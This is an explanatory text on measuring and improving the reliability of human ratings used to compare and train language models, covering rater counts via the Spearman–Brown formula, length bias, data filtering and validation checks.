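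Herzog (2014) describes an exception in ranking experiments by Stroop, where one person's repeated errors were as independent as different people's, so repeats worked as well as new raters. All these tasks also had correct answers. If a developer instead wants to know one user's taste, that user's leanings are part of the answer, and only repeats from the same user can reduce the noise around them.

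A related problem is that using the same raters on many items can increase the number of ratings needed to compare models. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated model comparisons by resampling real ratings. In one dataset, raters were grouped, and everyone in a group rated the same batch of 20 online comments. Detecting a difference in accuracy between two models took 500 ratings when the simulation ignored these groups and 2,500 when it kept them together.

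### How many raters are enough?

For scores, the Spearman–Brown formula extends the earlier calculation for two painting experts to any number of raters. If one rater's scores have reliability r, meaning the share of their variation that comes from the responses, the average of k raters' scores has reliability:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula assumes that each new rater is as good as the others and makes independent errors.

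*Same Words, Different Judgments* reports single-rater figures of 0.241 for text and 0.312 for speech, which the formula can convert into the number of raters needed. These figures measure agreement between the study's 94 raters, who scored responses to 100 prompts and never scored the same response twice.

| Reliability wanted | Raters needed for text | Raters needed for speech |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 ("moderate") | 4 | 3 |
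| 0.75 ("good") | 10 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 29 | 20 |

Reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take fewer raters with speech than with text, but more total rating time. Raters spent an average of 136 seconds on a pair of spoken responses and 79 seconds on a pair of written ones, so the total would be about 16 minutes for speech and 13 for text. The difference in reliability could also be due to chance (p = 0.09).

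The formula's break-even point doesn't depend on the number of raters. To break even, a protocol that doubles the time per text score would have to raise one rater's reliability from 0.241 to 0.388.

However, a panel's average scores can be fairly reliable even when its choice of the better response is not. On 30 of the prompts, the researchers randomly split each panel in half and checked whether both halves preferred the same response. The halves agreed on only 54% of prompts for text and 56% for speech, when chance would give 50%. Yet the whole panel's scores on those prompts had a reliability of 0.45 for text and 0.66 for speech.

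The likely reason is that the reliability figure also reflects differences between prompts. If both answers to a simple question are good and both answers to a hard one are bad, raters can give all four answers similar scores without agreeing on which answer to each question is better. A developer who needs preferences should calculate reliability from the difference between the two scores for each prompt.

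The study also tested whether AI ratings can show where extra raters are needed. When the AI's scores for two text responses were more than 23 points apart, one person's ratings matched the full panel's preference 78% of the time, compared with 49% when the scores were within three points. The researchers suggest using two raters instead of three where the AI's scores are far apart, which would cut the cost of those prompts by a third. Only a fifth of prompts qualified, so the total saving would be about 7%.

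Whether to buy more ratings per item or more items depends on what the ratings are for. For training a model, *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) recommends labelling many examples once each if labels are expensive, examples are cheap and workers are good enough. For comparing models, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each could give more reproducible results for the same budget. But in simulations by Pandita and colleagues, the best number of ratings per item ranged from 1 to 100, depending on the data and on whether the test used the majority label or the full spread of opinions.

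### What consistency can do for validity

Random error limits how closely scores can follow true quality. If each score is a stable part plus an error unrelated to the response, the correlation between scores and true quality can't exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. With a reliability of 0.49, the correlation is at most 0.70, even if the stable part measures quality perfectly. Raising reliability to 0.81 raises that limit to 0.90.

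Raising the cap helps only if the protocol still measures the same thing. The actual correlation is:

√reliability × correlation between the stable part and true quality

Suppose the stable part of the original scores correlates with quality at 0.9, so the scores themselves correlate with quality at 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. A new protocol raises reliability to 0.81, but the stable part of its scores correlates with quality at only 0.6. The new scores are more repeatable but less valid, because they correlate with quality at 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54.

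An instruction to prefer the longer response would make raters more consistent but less accurate. Suppose raters currently pick the better response on 80% of pairs, and the longer response is better on 65% of pairs. If the instruction leads them to pick the longer response 99% of the time, they will pick the better one only about 65% of the time.

| | Before the instruction | After the instruction |
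|---|---|---|
| Repeat agreement | 68% | 98% |
| One rater picks the better response | 80% | 65% |
| A majority of three picks the better response | 90% | 65% |

Comparing lengths is also quicker than judging quality, so the new protocol would look better on both consistency and speed. But the instruction to choose the longer response would improve a single rater's accuracy only if the longer response were better in more than about 80% of pairs.

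Developers are unlikely to give this instruction outright, but an instruction to prefer "thorough" answers could have a similar effect. Raters may also do it unprompted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they may prefer a longer response because it seems more helpful, or reward a confident answer that is wrong.

Whether raters read or hear the responses can affect what they value. One prompt in *Same Words, Different Judgments* asked for an interesting fact about fish. Response A gave three facts and Response B gave one. Raters who read the responses scored A higher (82 to 48), while those who listened scored B higher (91 to 58). One rater who read them praised A for giving several facts, and one who listened complained that the user had asked for only one.

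This was an extreme case that the researchers picked afterwards. Across all 100 prompts, readers and listeners preferred the same response on 53%. Most of the mismatch could be noise rather than a difference in what the formats measure, because two halves of the same panel agreed barely more often than 53% on the smaller set. A separate statistical model gives better evidence that listening shifted preferences on some prompts (p < 0.001).

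### Real gains and apparent ones

A gain in consistency is real if the same raters repeat more of their judgments on the same pairs. The average can also rise without a real gain, because difficult pairs or inconsistent raters are no longer in the data.

Suppose half the pairs are close and half are clear, and raters agree with their own earlier judgments on 52% of the close pairs and 90% of the clear ones. Their overall agreement is 71%. Discarding the close pairs raises it to 90%, although the raters are no more consistent on the clear pairs than before. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, agreement between readers and listeners also rose as the researchers restricted the comparison to pairs with larger score gaps.

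A common recipe for training data uses this kind of selection. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends having three annotators per pair and discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement. A 2–1 split is only 67% agreement, so the rule keeps only unanimous pairs. At p = 0.75, it would discard 56% of pairs. The remaining labels would be 96% accurate, compared with 84% if every pair were kept and labeled by majority vote.

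That could be worthwhile if every pair were equally hard. Each remaining pair would take about seven judgments, and collecting seven judgments on every pair would give 93% accuracy. But unanimous pairs are mostly easy ones, so a reward model trained on them would learn from few of the close choices it has to make later. Developers would miss this problem in testing if they filtered the test pairs too. For example, *ResponseRank* (2025) left ties out of both training and testing, although they made up 26% of the annotations. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only strong preferences, which removed nearly two thirds of its judgments.

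*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that a small reward model trained on 290,000 carefully curated pairs, 1.8% of a larger collection, beat the best earlier open reward model, which was nearly nine times its size. This is evidence that selecting data can improve training, but it doesn't show that any rater became more consistent.

Dropping inconsistent raters can appear to improve consistency through luck alone. Suppose every rater's true repeat agreement is 70%, and each repeats 20 pairs. If the developer keeps the half with the highest scores, their average will be about 78%, but it will fall back to about 70% on a fresh set of repeats. A developer should use one set of repeats to choose raters and another to measure their consistency. Even a real improvement may change whose views count. In PluriHarms, for example, filtering raters flipped some of the harm labels.

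Choosing the prompts carefully may be a better way to reduce noise, but it narrows what the results cover. Lee compared Chatbot Arena, where users write their own prompts, with MT-Bench, which has a fixed set. For the same pairs of models, the typical variance in results from prompt to prompt was about 1.5 times as high on Arena. Lee argues that MT-Bench therefore produces larger margins between models, but the published median margin is smaller on MT-Bench (28.5 percentage points) than on Arena (32.1). These medians cover different sets of models, so they don't establish which kind of prompt makes differences easier to detect.

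### Checking that judgments have improved

Known-answer items can show whether consistent raters are also choosing the right response. The obvious-winner pairs suggested earlier for catching overuse of ties would also reveal a preference for longer responses if the better response were the shorter one in half of the pairs. Raters who always pick the longer response would then score only 50%, however consistent they are.

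Screening items have to be hard enough to reveal a problem. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, raters first had to choose between a sensible response and a nonsensical one, and 9% of the text group and 13% of the speech group failed. But in a follow-up experiment, 10 of the 22 raters in one group passed the same kind of check and then gave nearly everything a similar score. Such raters could do very well on a repeat test. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (2016) uses expert-labelled items to estimate both a rater's skill and each item's difficulty, so that raters aren't judged to be poor because they received hard items.

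Most prompts have no known answer, so developers also need expert review. To save time, the experts can judge only the pairs whose majority label changed under the new protocol. They should not know which protocol produced which label. Suppose 120 of 1,000 labels changed, and the experts side with the new label on 75 and the old one on 45. The net improvement is 30 labels, or three percentage points, and a split this uneven would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.006). The developer can then decide whether three points justify the extra rater time. However, the experts must judge the quality that matters to users, or the review will show only that the new protocol matches the experts' taste.

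The people who wrote the prompts can provide a different check. A week later, a developer could ask a user which of two cover letters they sent and whether they would choose it again. This would catch a response that impressed raters but turned out to be useless. It would miss some factual errors, because a user can remain happy with false advice, so it can't replace known-answer items.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* came close to this check by comparing outside raters' scores with those of the users who had the original conversations. On a 100-point scale, the text raters' scores averaged only 0.4 points higher. The two groups were therefore about equally generous on average, but they could still have preferred opposite responses. The users also scored the responses during the conversation, before they could find out whether the advice worked.
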